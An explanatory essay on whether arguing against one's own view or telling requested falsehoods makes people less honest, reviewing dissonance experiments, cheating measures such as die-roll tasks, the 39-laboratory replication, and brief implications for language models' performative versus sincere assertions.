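# Does practising deception or arguing against one's own view make people less honest? The human evidence and its bearing on language models

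## What practice might change, and how honesty is measured

People often say things they do not believe because someone has asked them to. Debaters argue for sides assigned by lot, lawyers speak for clients they may privately doubt, actors play liars and murderers, and psychologists pay volunteers to praise tasks that bored them. Since the 1950s researchers have tested whether this kind of practice changes the person who does it. Most of their experiments test whether arguing for a position moves a person's own opinion towards it. Fewer test honesty itself, meaning whether people who say false things on request become more willing to deceive. The question now also applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write one-sided essays and invented characters for their users every day.

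In a famous experiment reported in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959), a student at Stanford University spends an hour filling a tray with spools and turning pegs, then takes money to tell the next participant that the hour was fun. What might be different about this student afterwards?

### Four things that could change

He may have come to believe that the pegs were rather enjoyable. He may remember the hour as livelier than it was. He may find lying easier, with less hesitation and less strain in keeping the story straight. Or he may have become more willing to lie when he would gain from it.

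Suppose that only his belief has changed, and the following week he sincerely tells a friend that the experiment was fun. He may be wrong about how he felt at the time, but he is not lying. On the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true. A politician who announces that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, does not lie even if there are no weapons. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, thinking that he is sending them to the wrong place, and the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, even though what he said was true. A change of belief can therefore make someone less accurate without weakening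 their intention to be honest, so an experiment that finds only a shift of opinion does not show that anyone became less honest.

Each of the other changes can also occur on its own. A witness who has rehearsed a false account of an evening may no longer be sure whether she left at ten or at midnight, though she is as unwilling as ever to commit perjury. A receptionist who tells callers twenty times a day that the manager is out will say it without hesitating, but she still knows he is in his office, and she may never lie on her own behalf. An employee who learns that nobody checks receipts may start claiming for taxi rides he did not take, while clearly remembering that he walked.

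Even people who are willing to lie, and practised at it, may do so in only one setting. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, quote the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who told an opponent after a hand that he had held a ten and a jack when he had held a ten and a six. Hellmuth regards such talk as part of bluffing and writes that "I never lie outside of poker". This is one man's account of himself, so it proves little.

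The changes can also reinforce one another. Someone who partly believes a story will presumably find it easier to tell, so a researcher who records only how fluently people lie cannot tell whether they have become better liars or more convinced of the story.

### Sincere and performative statements

A sincere assertion is a statement that the speaker presents to the listener as what he or she believes. A lie is therefore a sincere assertion too, because the liar presents as his belief something he disbelieves. A performative assertion is one that speaker and listener both understand to be part of a task, a role or an exercise. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, uses the same two terms and applies the norms of honesty only to sincere assertions. Claude therefore does not breach those norms by writing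 a persuasive essay, giving counterarguments, playing a role or even lying when a user asks it to.

A *requested falsehood* is a false or one-sided statement that a person makes because someone asked for it. A *self-serving lie* is one the speaker chooses to tell for personal gain.

A requested falsehood need not be performative, as the Stanford student shows. The experimenter had written the script and was not deceived, but the student set out to deceive the next participant, who, so far as he knew, took his words for an honest opinion. Two of the students in that experiment told her that the experimenter had hired them to say it, which made their statements performative again. The same difference can arise with a language model. A user who asks for a fake product review knows it is fake, but the shoppers who later read it do not. Askell and colleagues treat help of that kind as a question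 of avoiding harm, not of the model's own honesty.

An actor who announces on stage that he has poisoned the king is a clear case of performative assertion, since the audience knows that a playwright wrote the line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an exception, in which an actor delivers a line about the shortness of his life to make the audience think that he himself is dying. On the traditional definition of lying, he would be lying even though he spoke the line exactly as written.

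A debater's speech is performative as long as the judges know that she did not choose her side. They then have little reason to take her conclusion as her own view, but if she invents a statistic, they will probably believe it. Similarly, jurors understand that a lawyer speaks for a client, so they have no reason to hear "the evidence points to another man" in her closing argument as her private opinion, but they may well rely on her account of what a witness said. The employee who files a false expense claim presents it as true, knows that it is not, and keeps the money. This is a self-serving lie, and of the four cases it is the closest to what most people mean by dishonesty. If his manager had told him to pad the claim, it would also be a requested falsehood, and the accounts department would be just as deceived.

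### Dice, coins and messages

Researchers can use ratings to measure changes in belief, recall tests to measure changes in memory, and response times to measure some of the effort of lying. Willingness to lie is harder to measure, because people who have become less honest may also be less honest when asked about it. Researchers therefore put people in situations where they could benefit from lying and observe what they do.

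Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, asked students in Zurich to roll a die in private and report the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that number of Swiss francs, and a 6 earned nothing. The experimenters encouraged everyone to roll several times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but actually so that nobody could tell the first roll from the die afterwards. Anyone may roll a 5, so lying can be detected only in the group totals. Honest reports would put about 16.7% of people on each number, but of 389 first-time participants, 35% reported a 5 and only 6.4% reported a 6.

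The researchers drew two estimates from these figures. Hardly anyone has a reason to claim a 6 falsely, so the people who reported one were presumably honest. Honest people roll a 6 one time in six, so the honest share of the whole group is about six times 6.4%, or 39%. At most 22% of people would claim the maximum whatever they rolled. This figure is the excess of 5s over one sixth, multiplied by 6/5 because one in six of these people really does roll a 5. There were also too many 4s (27%), which suggests that some people lied but claimed less than the maximum. Modesty about money explains little of this, since 29 of 34 other participants took the full five francs when they could simply name their payment, with no die involved.

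A coin makes the arithmetic simpler. Suppose that 100 people each toss a fair coin in private, that heads wins a prize, and that 60 of them report heads. About 50 should have won and 50 lost. The ten surplus winners must have come from the 50 losers, so the estimated share of would-be losers who lied is

(60 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.20, or 20%.

This is 20% of the people who had something to gain from lying, and 10% of the whole group. The estimate assumes that no winner reported a loss and that the coins fell exactly evenly, which they seldom do. A group of 100 honest people will report at least 60 heads about 3% of the time, but a group of 20 will report at least 12, the same proportion, about a quarter of the time. Comparing two groups takes even more people. For example, 100 people who had practised lying might report 60 heads, while 100 people without that practice report 50. A gap at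 least that wide would appear about one time in six even if the groups were equally honest.

In a sender-receiver game, the experimenter can see each lie. Battigalli and his co-authors describe the original version by the economist Uri Gneezy, in which only the sender knows what options A and B would pay each player. The sender tells the receiver which option will earn the receiver more, and the receiver chooses. When a successful lie gained the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36% of senders lied. When it cost the receiver $10 but still gained the sender $1, 17% lied. When $10 was at stake for both, 52% lied. Gneezy also ran versions in which the sender chose the option directly, without having to say anything. Far more people then took the selfish option (66%, 42% and 91%, respectively), which suggests that many were reluctant to lie for money they would otherwise have taken.

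One weakness of the game is that a sender who expects not to be believed can mislead by telling the truth, which the experimenter will count as honesty. Some players may also regard a false message as a move that the rules allow, much as Hellmuth regards his table talk.

In other tasks, chance does not supply an honest baseline, so researchers have to measure one. In the matrix task, people search grids of numbers for pairs that add up to ten, then report how many grids they solved and collect the money. The experimenter checks the answers of a control group to find out how many grids people really solve. If the control group averages 5 out of 20 and the self-reporting group claims 8, the self-reporting group has claimed (8 − 5) / (20 − 5), or 20%, of the grids it did not solve. In similar studies that ask people to estimate the money in a jar of coins, the baseline is the estimates people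 make when they gain nothing by exaggerating.

### How far to trust the measures

These temptations are small and artificial, but people's responses to them do seem to reflect real honesty. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled 90 studies using private dice rolls, coin tosses and similar draws, with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The paper also cites several studies in which behaviour in the task correlated with cheating outside the laboratory.

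However, different measures of honesty can give different results. Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 565 experiments in *The Truth About Lies* (2019) and estimated that about half of participants lied in sender-receiver games, die rolls and matrix tasks, but only about 30% did in coin tosses. According to *Incentives and cheating*, bigger rewards also lead to more lies in the sender-receiver game, but generally not in private reports of die rolls. A study that finds no effect of practice on lying about coin tosses therefore doesn't rule out an effect on lies told directly to another person.

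Lying can also increase for reasons other than practice. In Zurich, 111 people happened to take part twice, and the share reporting a 4 or a 5 rose from 52% to 77%. Lying may have become easier for them, or they may have learned that nothing happens to people who report a 5. The study had no comparison group to separate these explanations, and in the pooled data of Abeler and colleagues, repetition was associated with lower reports. To show that practice itself makes people less honest, an experimenter has to randomly assign some people to practise and others not to, then tempt both groups in the same way.

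The usual way to express the resulting difference is the effect size d:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary around their group's average, and the pooled figure combines the two groups' standard deviations. Suppose people rate a tax on a nine-point scale. Those who have written a speech in favour of it give an average rating of 5.6, those who have not give 5.0, and the pooled standard deviation is 2.0. Then d = 0.6 / 2.0 = 0.3. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average speechwriter rates the tax higher than about 62% of the other group do. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The same d can describe a shift in opinion or a shift in cheating, so readers need to know what the researchers measured to interpret it.

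Published effects also tend to be too large, because striking results are easier to publish. Gerlach and colleagues found signs of this publication bias in almost all the measures of dishonesty they examined. One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data, so that they cannot pick whichever comparison happened to work. Another is multi-laboratory replication, in which many teams run the same procedure on new participants and publish all the results together. This makes it much harder to mistake a chance result in one sample for a general fact about people.

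## Essays and speeches against one's own opinion

The Stanford experiment with the spools and pegs is the best-known example of *induced compliance*, a method in which researchers get people to act against an attitude and then measure whether the attitude has changed. The act is usually *counterattitudinal advocacy*, a speech or essay for a position the person does not hold. Psychologists have published more than a hundred such experiments, and textbooks have long presented them as leading evidence for the theory of *cognitive dissonance*. In 2024 a far larger replication found that writing an essay against one's own view shifts opinions a little. Most versions of the theory had predicted that the shift depends on having freely chosen to write, but the replication found no sign of this.

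### Why a small payment should change more minds

Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict, and that they try to reduce it by changing one or the other. He called this cognitive dissonance.

The Stanford student found the hour dull but has just told someone that it was fun. If he had a good outside reason for saying so, that reason explains his behaviour, and he can go on thinking the hour dull without much unease. If he had hardly any reason, he is uncomfortable at having misled a stranger for almost nothing. He can't take back what he said, but he can relieve the discomfort by changing his opinion, because if the pegs were fairly enjoyable, he told the truth.

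Festinger and Carlsmith expressed the idea as a ratio. The amount of dissonance depends on

D / (D + C)

where D is the combined weight of everything the student knows that conflicts with his statement, and C is the combined weight of everything that supports it, such as a payment or a threat. Suppose his low opinion of the tasks has a weight of 4. A small payment with a weight of 1 gives 4/5, or 0.8, while a large payment with a weight of 16 gives 4/20, or 0.2. Nobody knows how to measure such weights, so in practice the formula predicts only which group will change more.

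Dissonance theory predicts the most change of opinion when a payment is only just enough to persuade someone to make the statement, because a smaller payment would produce no statement and so no dissonance. In 1953 the psychologist Herbert Kelman reasoned, as many people would, that a bigger reward for saying something would lead to a bigger change of opinion. His data suggested the opposite, but more people had agreed to make the statement when the reward was large, so the groups he compared contained different kinds of people.

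Being ordered to argue against one's own opinion, like being paid well to do it, should reduce opinion change because it gives the writer an excuse. Someone whose boss told her to write a press release she disagrees with can blame the boss, so she should change her opinion less than someone who could have refused.

### One dollar and twenty dollars

Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 students do dull tasks, then asked 51 of them to mislead the next participant by praising the tasks. They offered some of these students $1 and others $20, which is worth more than $200 today. The other 20 students were not asked to mislead anyone. The next participant was actually a young woman working for the experimenters. When a student praised the tasks, she replied that a friend had found the experiment boring and had advised her to get out of it. Most students then assured her that it was very interesting.

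Each student then met an interviewer who did not know the student's group and appeared to be running a separate survey of the department's experiments. The interviewer asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting). After the experimenters discarded 11 students, 20 remained in each group. Those who had misled nobody gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who had lied for $20 gave a similar rating, −0.05, while those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35.

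The $1 group differed significantly from both the other paid group (p = 0.03, d ≈ 0.7) and the students who had not lied (p = 0.02, d ≈ 0.8). The d values were converted from the published test statistics. The students also rated how much they had learned about their own abilities, which they had not lied about, and the groups barely differed on this rating.

The experimenters recorded the conversations with a hidden tape recorder, and two raters who did not know the payments scored each one for content, persuasiveness and time spent discussing the tasks. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure, so the result does not come from the $1 students arguing harder and persuading themselves.

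The discarded students are more of a worry, because the experimenters removed 7 of the 27 they had offered $1 but only 4 of the 24 they had offered $20. Five of the 11 suspected the real purpose of the experiment, three refused the job, two admitted to the woman that they had been hired, and one demanded her phone number so that he could explain everything later. People who refuse to tell a lie, or hurry to correct it, may also be the least likely to talk themselves into believing it. Removing more students from the $1 group could therefore have raised its average, but the groups are too small to tell by how much.

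### From payment to free choice

Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones (1967) argued that the effect of payment depended on whether people felt able to refuse. They paid students either a smaller or a larger sum to write essays against their own views. When students were free to decline, the smaller payment changed their opinions more, as at Stanford, but when the experimenter simply assigned the task, the larger payment did. The two experiments had 55 and 50 participants, in five groups each, so every average came from about ten people.

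Later researchers mostly varied whether people had a choice about writing, rather than how much they were paid. In the standard version, an experimenter tells students that their university is considering an unpopular policy and needs arguments in its favour. The experimenter tells some students that writing is entirely up to them and tells others to begin. All of them then rate the policy.

Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper ran a well-regarded experiment of this kind in 1983, using a proposed ban on alcohol on campus. They measured attitudes one to three weeks beforehand and selected 30 students who opposed the ban. Ten chose to write in favour of it, ten were told to write in favour of it, and ten chose to write against it, in line with their opinions. Those who chose to argue for the ban moved furthest towards it, with an effect size of d = 2.40. If attitudes follow a bell curve, an effect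 that large puts the average person in one group beyond about 99% of the other. With so few people, the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.40 to 3.37).

Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, give smaller figures. Kenworthy and colleagues (2011) found an average effect of d = 0.81 for induced compliance, the largest among the methods for studying dissonance that they compared. Kim and colleagues (2014) found about 0.51. Both figures would still be fairly large for social psychology, where the average published effect is about 0.43.

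But a pooled estimate is affected by the weaknesses of the studies in it. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, tabulated 104 earlier experiments that used essays and varied choice. Half of them had 13.5 or fewer people per group, and none was preregistered. When two groups of that size are compared directly, the difference reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the observed d is about 0.8 or more. If journals mostly published significant results from groups this small, the published average could be near 0.8 even if the true effect were much smaller. None of the 104 experiments had the 86 people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.43.

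### The replication in 39 laboratories

For *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based the procedure on Croyle and Cooper's experiment, and outside experts approved the design and main analyses before data collection. They excluded some students, mostly those who had guessed the study's purpose or would not be students there the following year, which left 3,822.

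In nearly all the laboratories, the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. Two laboratories where a fee rise made no sense used harder exams or classes at six in the morning instead. Most students had rated the policy at least a week earlier in an online survey that also covered other subjects. In the laboratory, they read that a university committee was considering the policy, already had enough arguments against it, and wanted arguments in favour, "whatever one's personal opinion". They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, which would supposedly go straight to the committee.

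The experimenter told one group that taking part was completely voluntary. They agreed aloud and signed a form saying that they would receive their payment or course credit whether or not they wrote the essay. A second group got the same essay task, but the experimenter just told them to start. A third group had the same free choice as the first but wrote a neutral essay about which other topics future committees should look into. This avoided a problem with Croyle and Cooper's comparison group, who had argued for their own side and may have hardened their opinions by doing so.

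These essays were closer to performative assertion than the conversation at Stanford was, because the committee had asked for one-sided arguments. The students may well have worried that their essays would help raise their own fees, but they did not have to deceive anyone. The replication therefore tested advocacy, and it is only indirect evidence about what lying does to people.

The table gives the average answers of each group. Higher numbers mean more of whatever the row describes.

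| | Essay for the policy, free to refuse | Essay for the policy, on instruction | Neutral essay, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy beforehand (1 to 9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support for the policy afterwards (1 to 9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Average change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
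| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

The earlier ratings and the average changes come from the roughly 2,700 students who answered both times, so the rows do not subtract exactly.

Free choice made no detectable difference. Students who could refuse were, if anything, very slightly less favourable to the policy afterwards than those who had followed an instruction (d = −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.04). The top of that interval is about 0.08 of a point on the nine-point scale, less than a tenth of the effect in Kim and colleagues' meta-analysis. The study was large enough to show that any effect of choice in the predicted direction is probably tiny in this procedure.

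People who had freely written in favour of the policy supported it more than those who had written the neutral essay (d = 0.26, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.34). The gap was slightly larger when measured as change since the first survey (d = 0.31). Vaidis and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged four questions about the policy instead of using one, and the results did not vary significantly between laboratories.

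The shift was small. The writers moved up by 1.00 point on average, but the neutral group, who had written nothing about the policy, moved up by 0.47, so only about half a point can be credited to the essay. The neutral group's rise may be partly an artefact of the scale, since students who start near the bottom have little room to move down. After writing, the free group's average was 2.60, well below the midpoint of 5. Because the lowest possible score is 1, at most 40% of the group can have scored 5 or more. At least 60% of these students, and probably many more, therefore still opposed the policy they had just defended. Changes varied more among the essay writers than in the neutral group, so some writers may have softened by several points while others did not move at all.

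The main analysis kept everyone in their randomly assigned group, including 28 students who refused to write and 362 who did not follow the instructions. Earlier researchers usually dropped such people, which carries the same risk as discarding the students at Stanford. In the replication, dropping them removed 11% of those who were free to refuse and 6% of those who were not. This moved the difference between the two groups slightly towards the predicted result, but it remained indistinguishable from zero (d = 0.015).

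Sleegers, one of the two lead authors, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that the shift in opinion after writing tends to support the theory's core idea. Festinger's original account does centre on the conflict between belief and action, and free choice became important later. But the neutral group was not thinking of reasons to raise fees, so the shift may instead have happened because people infer their opinions from their own behaviour, or because writers persuade themselves with the arguments they produce.

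The ratings of discomfort leave it unclear whether discomfort changed students' opinions. Students felt more conflicted when they wrote against their own opinion, as the theory requires. But among the free writers, those who felt the most discomfort ended up the least favourable to the policy. If discomfort had pushed people to change their minds, one would expect the reverse. Students who changed their opinion may, however, have already relieved their discomfort by the time they reported it, since the questions about feelings came last. Or the strongest opponents of higher fees may have hated writing the essay and would have kept their opinion in any case. Vaidis and colleagues had not designed the study to separate these possibilities and drew no firm conclusion.

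### Did the instructed writers feel too free?

The most serious objection comes from Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2024), who argued in a commentary on the replication that the students instructed to write still felt free enough to experience dissonance. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 9, close to the middle. If so, they would have changed their opinions for the same reason as the other writers, and comparing the two groups would be uninformative.

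Sleegers and colleagues agreed that the rating was higher than in most earlier work, but they found nine earlier studies in which the "low-choice" group had felt even freer and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also pointed out that dissonance researchers have never agreed on how choice works. Some think people change more the freer they feel, while others think there is a threshold.

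The objection is much stronger if opinions change once perceived freedom passes a threshold. The free writers rated their freedom about two points higher than the instructed writers, a large difference by psychologists' standards (d = 0.77). If each increase in perceived freedom added some change of opinion, a gap of that size should have produced a detectable difference in opinion in a study of nearly 4,000 people. But if a moderate sense of freedom is enough, both groups might have passed the threshold. The replication cannot exclude that, and neither side has shown where such a threshold would lie.

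Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, ignored the assigned groups and sorted students by how free they said they had felt. Among students who wrote for the policy, only those who reported a lot of freedom moved towards the essay's position. This resembles the classic effect, but felt freedom was not assigned, so the correlation could arise without dissonance. Students who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free because they resented the task, and may also have refused to change their minds. Students who generally feel in control of their lives may also be more relaxed about changing their minds. Sleegers and colleagues raised both possibilities and noted that the analysis was not preregistered. They also pointed out that people in the neutral group who felt freer became less favourable to the policy, which dissonance theory does not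 obviously explain. The reanalysis also assumes that opinion change rises steadily with felt freedom, which fits badly with the threshold on which the other objection depends.

Pauer and his co-authors also suggested that, because consent forms now stress that participation is voluntary, participants may no longer feel that an experimenter's instructions are compulsory. Sleegers and colleagues had some sympathy for this idea but noted that researchers using similar procedures were still publishing positive results in 2017, 2018 and 2019. If Pauer's suggestion is right, the old finding may have been true of students in the 1960s but be very hard to reproduce under present rules.

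Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also objected to details of the procedure. They argued that students wearing masks during the pandemic may have blamed their discomfort on the masks, and that a short filler task before the essay may have made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that masks should then also have eliminated the difference between the policy essay and the neutral one. That reply works only if dissonance caused the difference. If the students had persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments, masks could have suppressed the dissonance without removing the change in opinion that self-persuasion produced. Sleegers and colleagues' reply about the filler task is more convincing. People are nearly always doing something else before they act against their opinions, so an effect that a few minutes of unrelated work can abolish would seldom occur outside a laboratory.

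Sleegers and colleagues concluded that the effect of choice is not reliable in the experiment that made it famous, and that anyone who still believes in the effect should specify the conditions in advance and test them on large samples. They did not claim to have refuted cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have also studied by other methods. Their conclusions seem fair, because the older experiments are too small to outweigh the replication, and the reanalysis at most justifies a new experiment in which the instructed group actually feels that it has no choice.

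The argument has continued since. *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods* describes "messy methods" as a neglected reason why experiments on motivation and emotion fail to replicate, and offers guidelines that start with the layout of the laboratory room. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a registered plan to test whether effects in the replication's data are stronger among people who see themselves as more independent of others, and in more individualistic countries. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, disputes the 1956 account that a flying-saucer group began recruiting after its predicted flood did not come, and reports that the leader recanted and the group dissolved.

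*Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, another commentary, cites evidence from outside the laboratory. It reports that military conscription does not produce the self-justification that the theory predicts, and that harsher initiation rituals in student fraternities are not associated with greater solidarity. The fraternities are the better test because their members choose to join. Conscripts can explain what they do by the fact that they were forced to serve, so the classic theory would not predict much change in their opinions.

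The dispute over choice also extends to language models. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) report in *Reply to Cummins et al.* that after GPT-4o wrote essays about Vladimir Putin, the opinions it expressed shifted more when it had ostensibly chosen which side to argue.

### Readiness to lie, and how long the shift lasts

None of these experiments tested whether participants became more willing to deceive anyone. The 39 laboratories asked students about the policy, their freedom of choice, their feelings and their view of themselves. They could easily have added a private coin toss with a small prize for reporting a win. With about 1,000 people in each group, this test would have had roughly a four in five chance of detecting a rise in reported wins from 60% to 66%.

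Dissonance theory does not predict the result of such a test. A student who comes to believe that the pegs were fun no longer has to think of himself as someone who lied, so his standards of honesty may not change. But people can also reduce dissonance by playing down the importance of what they did or denying responsibility for it, as in earlier studies that Vaidis and colleagues mention. A student who decides that a small lie to a stranger doesn't matter has kept an accurate opinion of the pegs, and he might well find the next lie easier. Researchers who ask only about the pegs would record no change in him.

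Festinger and Carlsmith looked for one such excuse. They asked students how scientifically important the experiment was, reasoning that a lie told for valuable research is easier to live with. The $1 group gave somewhat higher ratings than the $20 group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The difference between the $1 group and the students who had told no lie was even smaller.

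The ratings at Stanford may also not all have been honest. A student who had misled someone for a dollar had a motive to appear sincere, and he could do so by telling the interviewer too that he had enjoyed himself. The experimenters tried to prevent this by presenting the interview as a separate survey, and the instructor had urged everyone in class to be completely frank. If these precautions failed in some cases, part of the apparent change of belief was a second lie. Students could also misreport their views after writing the essays, although a student typing alone in a cubicle has less reason to try to appear sincere.

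These studies also do not show how long a changed opinion lasts. Festinger and Carlsmith's students gave their ratings within minutes of the conversation, and the students in the replication gave theirs directly after the essay. Both teams then revealed the true purpose, as ethics requires, so a follow-up a month later would have measured people who knew that no committee would receive their arguments, or that the young woman was working with the experimenters. To find out whether the half-point shift lasts, researchers would have to delay the explanation or study people who argue against their own views outside experiments.

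## How producing arguments can persuade the person who produces them

In the 39 laboratories, students who wrote in favour of higher fees ended up about half a point more sympathetic to them than students who wrote about something else. Dissonance theory attributes such shifts to discomfort, but psychologists have also proposed explanations that don't require it. In *biased search*, the writer looks only for reasons on one side, and those reasons come to mind when she next forms an opinion. In *self-perception*, she concludes from having written the essay that she must partly agree with it. In *self-deception*, she comes to believe her case because believing it makes her more convincing.

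The replication gives some reason to look for explanations other than discomfort. Vaidis and colleagues compared the fee essays with the neutral essays while holding the students' feelings statistically constant. If discomfort had changed the students' minds, this adjustment should have shrunk the gap between the two groups. The gap was 0.46 of a point before the adjustment, 0.51 after adjusting for how uncomfortable students had felt, and 0.63 after adjusting for how conflicted they had felt. The test is not decisive, because students rated their feelings only after giving their opinion.

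### Looking for reasons on one side

A student asked to defend higher fees searches her memory for points in favour, such as smaller classes or more money for bursaries. The task gives her no reason to look for objections. When someone then asks what she thinks, the points she has just found are the easiest to recall, and they influence her more than they would have before the task. This can happen without her feeling uneasy, and it makes no difference whether she volunteered.

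Irving Janis and Bert King provided early evidence in 1954. They had students take turns giving an informal talk from a prepared outline, as if they sincerely believed it, while other students listened. The talks were about the future of cinemas, the supply of meat and the search for a cure for the common cold. On cinemas and meat, the speakers moved further towards the position in the outline than the listeners did. On the cold cure, speaking made little difference. The speakers on that topic had kept closer to the outline, so Janis and King suspected that improvising had helped persuade the speakers on the other two.

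They tested this in 1956 with a text about military service for students. One group read it silently and then gave a talk without it, another read it aloud, and a third only read it silently. The improvisers changed their opinions most. People who read aloud were more satisfied with their performance than the improvisers were, so pride in having spoken well does not explain the result. If people simply inferred their opinions from their actions, these two groups should have changed by similar amounts, because reading a speech aloud is much the same public act as improvising one. The difference therefore favours biased search as the explanation, although improvising may also have felt more like speaking for oneself.

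People may persuade themselves without giving a speech. *Experimental Induction of Biased Systematic Processing* (Killeya and Johnson, 1998) describes a method called directed thinking, in which the experimenter tells people which kind of thoughts to produce about a proposal. Vaidis and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that generating arguments can change a person's attitude even when someone else has assigned the side.

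*Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, offers several reasons why arguments people produce themselves are persuasive. People correct less for their own thoughts, and they don't resist them as they might resist pressure from someone else. They also choose the reasons they find most compelling. Someone who opposes higher fees but has to defend them is therefore likely to think of arguments that could persuade an opponent.

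Supplied arguments can still change what people do. *Convince Yourself to Do the Right Thing* (Lemmen, Keizer and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment on obeying a rule. The researchers gave some people arguments for the rule, asked others to think of their own, and did both with a third group. All three groups complied more than a control group, but only people who had generated the arguments themselves rated the rule as more important than the control group did.

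Producing more arguments does not always make them more persuasive to the person producing them. *Train to sustain*, an evaluation of a vitality training course, cites research in which one or two self-generated arguments persuaded people more than ten supplied ones, even when the supplied ones were rated higher in quality. The advantage faded when people had to come up with many. Someone who struggles to think of more than two reasons may take the difficulty as a sign that the case is weak. The importance of the issue also seems to matter. Sarup (1981), in *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, found that improvising a role changed opinions more than passively receiving the arguments did, but only on the more important of two issues.

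Biased search fits the fee essays well. The free and the instructed writers had the same task and five minutes to do it, so their opinions should have shifted equally, and they did. Biased search may also explain why the most uncomfortable writers ended up the least favourable to the policy, since they may have found no argument they respected. Raters in the replication scored the persuasiveness of each essay from 1 to 4, but Vaidis and colleagues left those scores for later analysis. The scores could be used to test whether, among students who started with the same opinion, those who wrote more persuasive essays shifted more, as they should have if biased search is right.

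Some other results fit less well. At Stanford, the students paid $20 argued slightly better than those paid $1 but changed their opinions less, although with 20 people in each group this may have been chance. *Re-Examining the Agentic Shift* reports that self-persuasion worked better in people who had just had a strong sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. If that held generally, students free to refuse the essay should have changed their opinions more than those told to write it.

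### Inferring an opinion from one's own behaviour

Daryl Bem proposed in 1967 that people often learn their own attitudes the way they learn other people's, by looking at behaviour and its circumstances. A woman who notices that she has reread the same novel four times may decide that she likes it more than she had realised. On this view, the Stanford student remembers telling someone that the pegs were fun. He attributes the remark to the money if he received $20, but concludes that he probably meant it if he received $1.

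Bem described the experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess how a participant had rated the tasks. They guessed that a man paid $1 had enjoyed himself more than a man paid $20. The outsiders had misled nobody and had no discomfort to relieve, so ordinary inference is enough to produce the same pattern. The students themselves may have reasoned differently, because they had spent an hour doing the tasks and the outsiders had not.

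For years, self-perception theory and dissonance theory predicted the same results in most experiments. In 1977, Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper suggested that each theory applied to a different kind of essay. Self-perception would apply when people argue for a position that is more extreme than their own but still acceptable to them, and dissonance when they argue for one they reject. To separate the two, the experimenters told some writers that the booth they were sitting in might make them tense. Writers who blamed the booth for their unease would not need to change their opinions to relieve it, but they could still infer their opinions from what they had written. When people had argued for a position they rejected, being able to blame the booth kept their opinions from changing. People who had argued for an acceptable position changed their opinions even when they could blame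 the booth.

If Fazio and his co-authors were right, self-perception played little part in the fee essays, because nearly all the students were defending something they rejected. But the 1977 experiment also relied on comparing people who chose to write with people who were told to, and 39 laboratories failed to reproduce the difference between such groups, so the limit it set on self-perception is uncertain.

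Vaidis and colleagues doubt the self-perception account for a different reason. The theory involves no unpleasant feelings, yet the students who wrote for the policy reported more of them. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the students could have felt uncomfortable while writing and still inferred their opinions from what they wrote. Vaidis and colleagues' own analysis of the students' feelings also suggests that discomfort did not cause the change in opinion.

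The missing effect of choice is a bigger problem for self-perception theory. Bem's outsiders discounted what a man said for $20, so they should also discount what a student writes because an experimenter told her to. Self-perception theory therefore predicts a larger shift in students who write freely, as the classic version of dissonance theory does. A defender could reply, as some dissonance researchers have, that the instructed students still felt moderately free. People may also be bad at discounting. Edward Jones and Victor Harris found in 1967 that readers treated an essay about Fidel Castro as a sign of the writer's real opinion even when they knew the writer had not chosen which side to argue. If people read their own essays in the same way, an assigned essay could shift them as much as a voluntary one.

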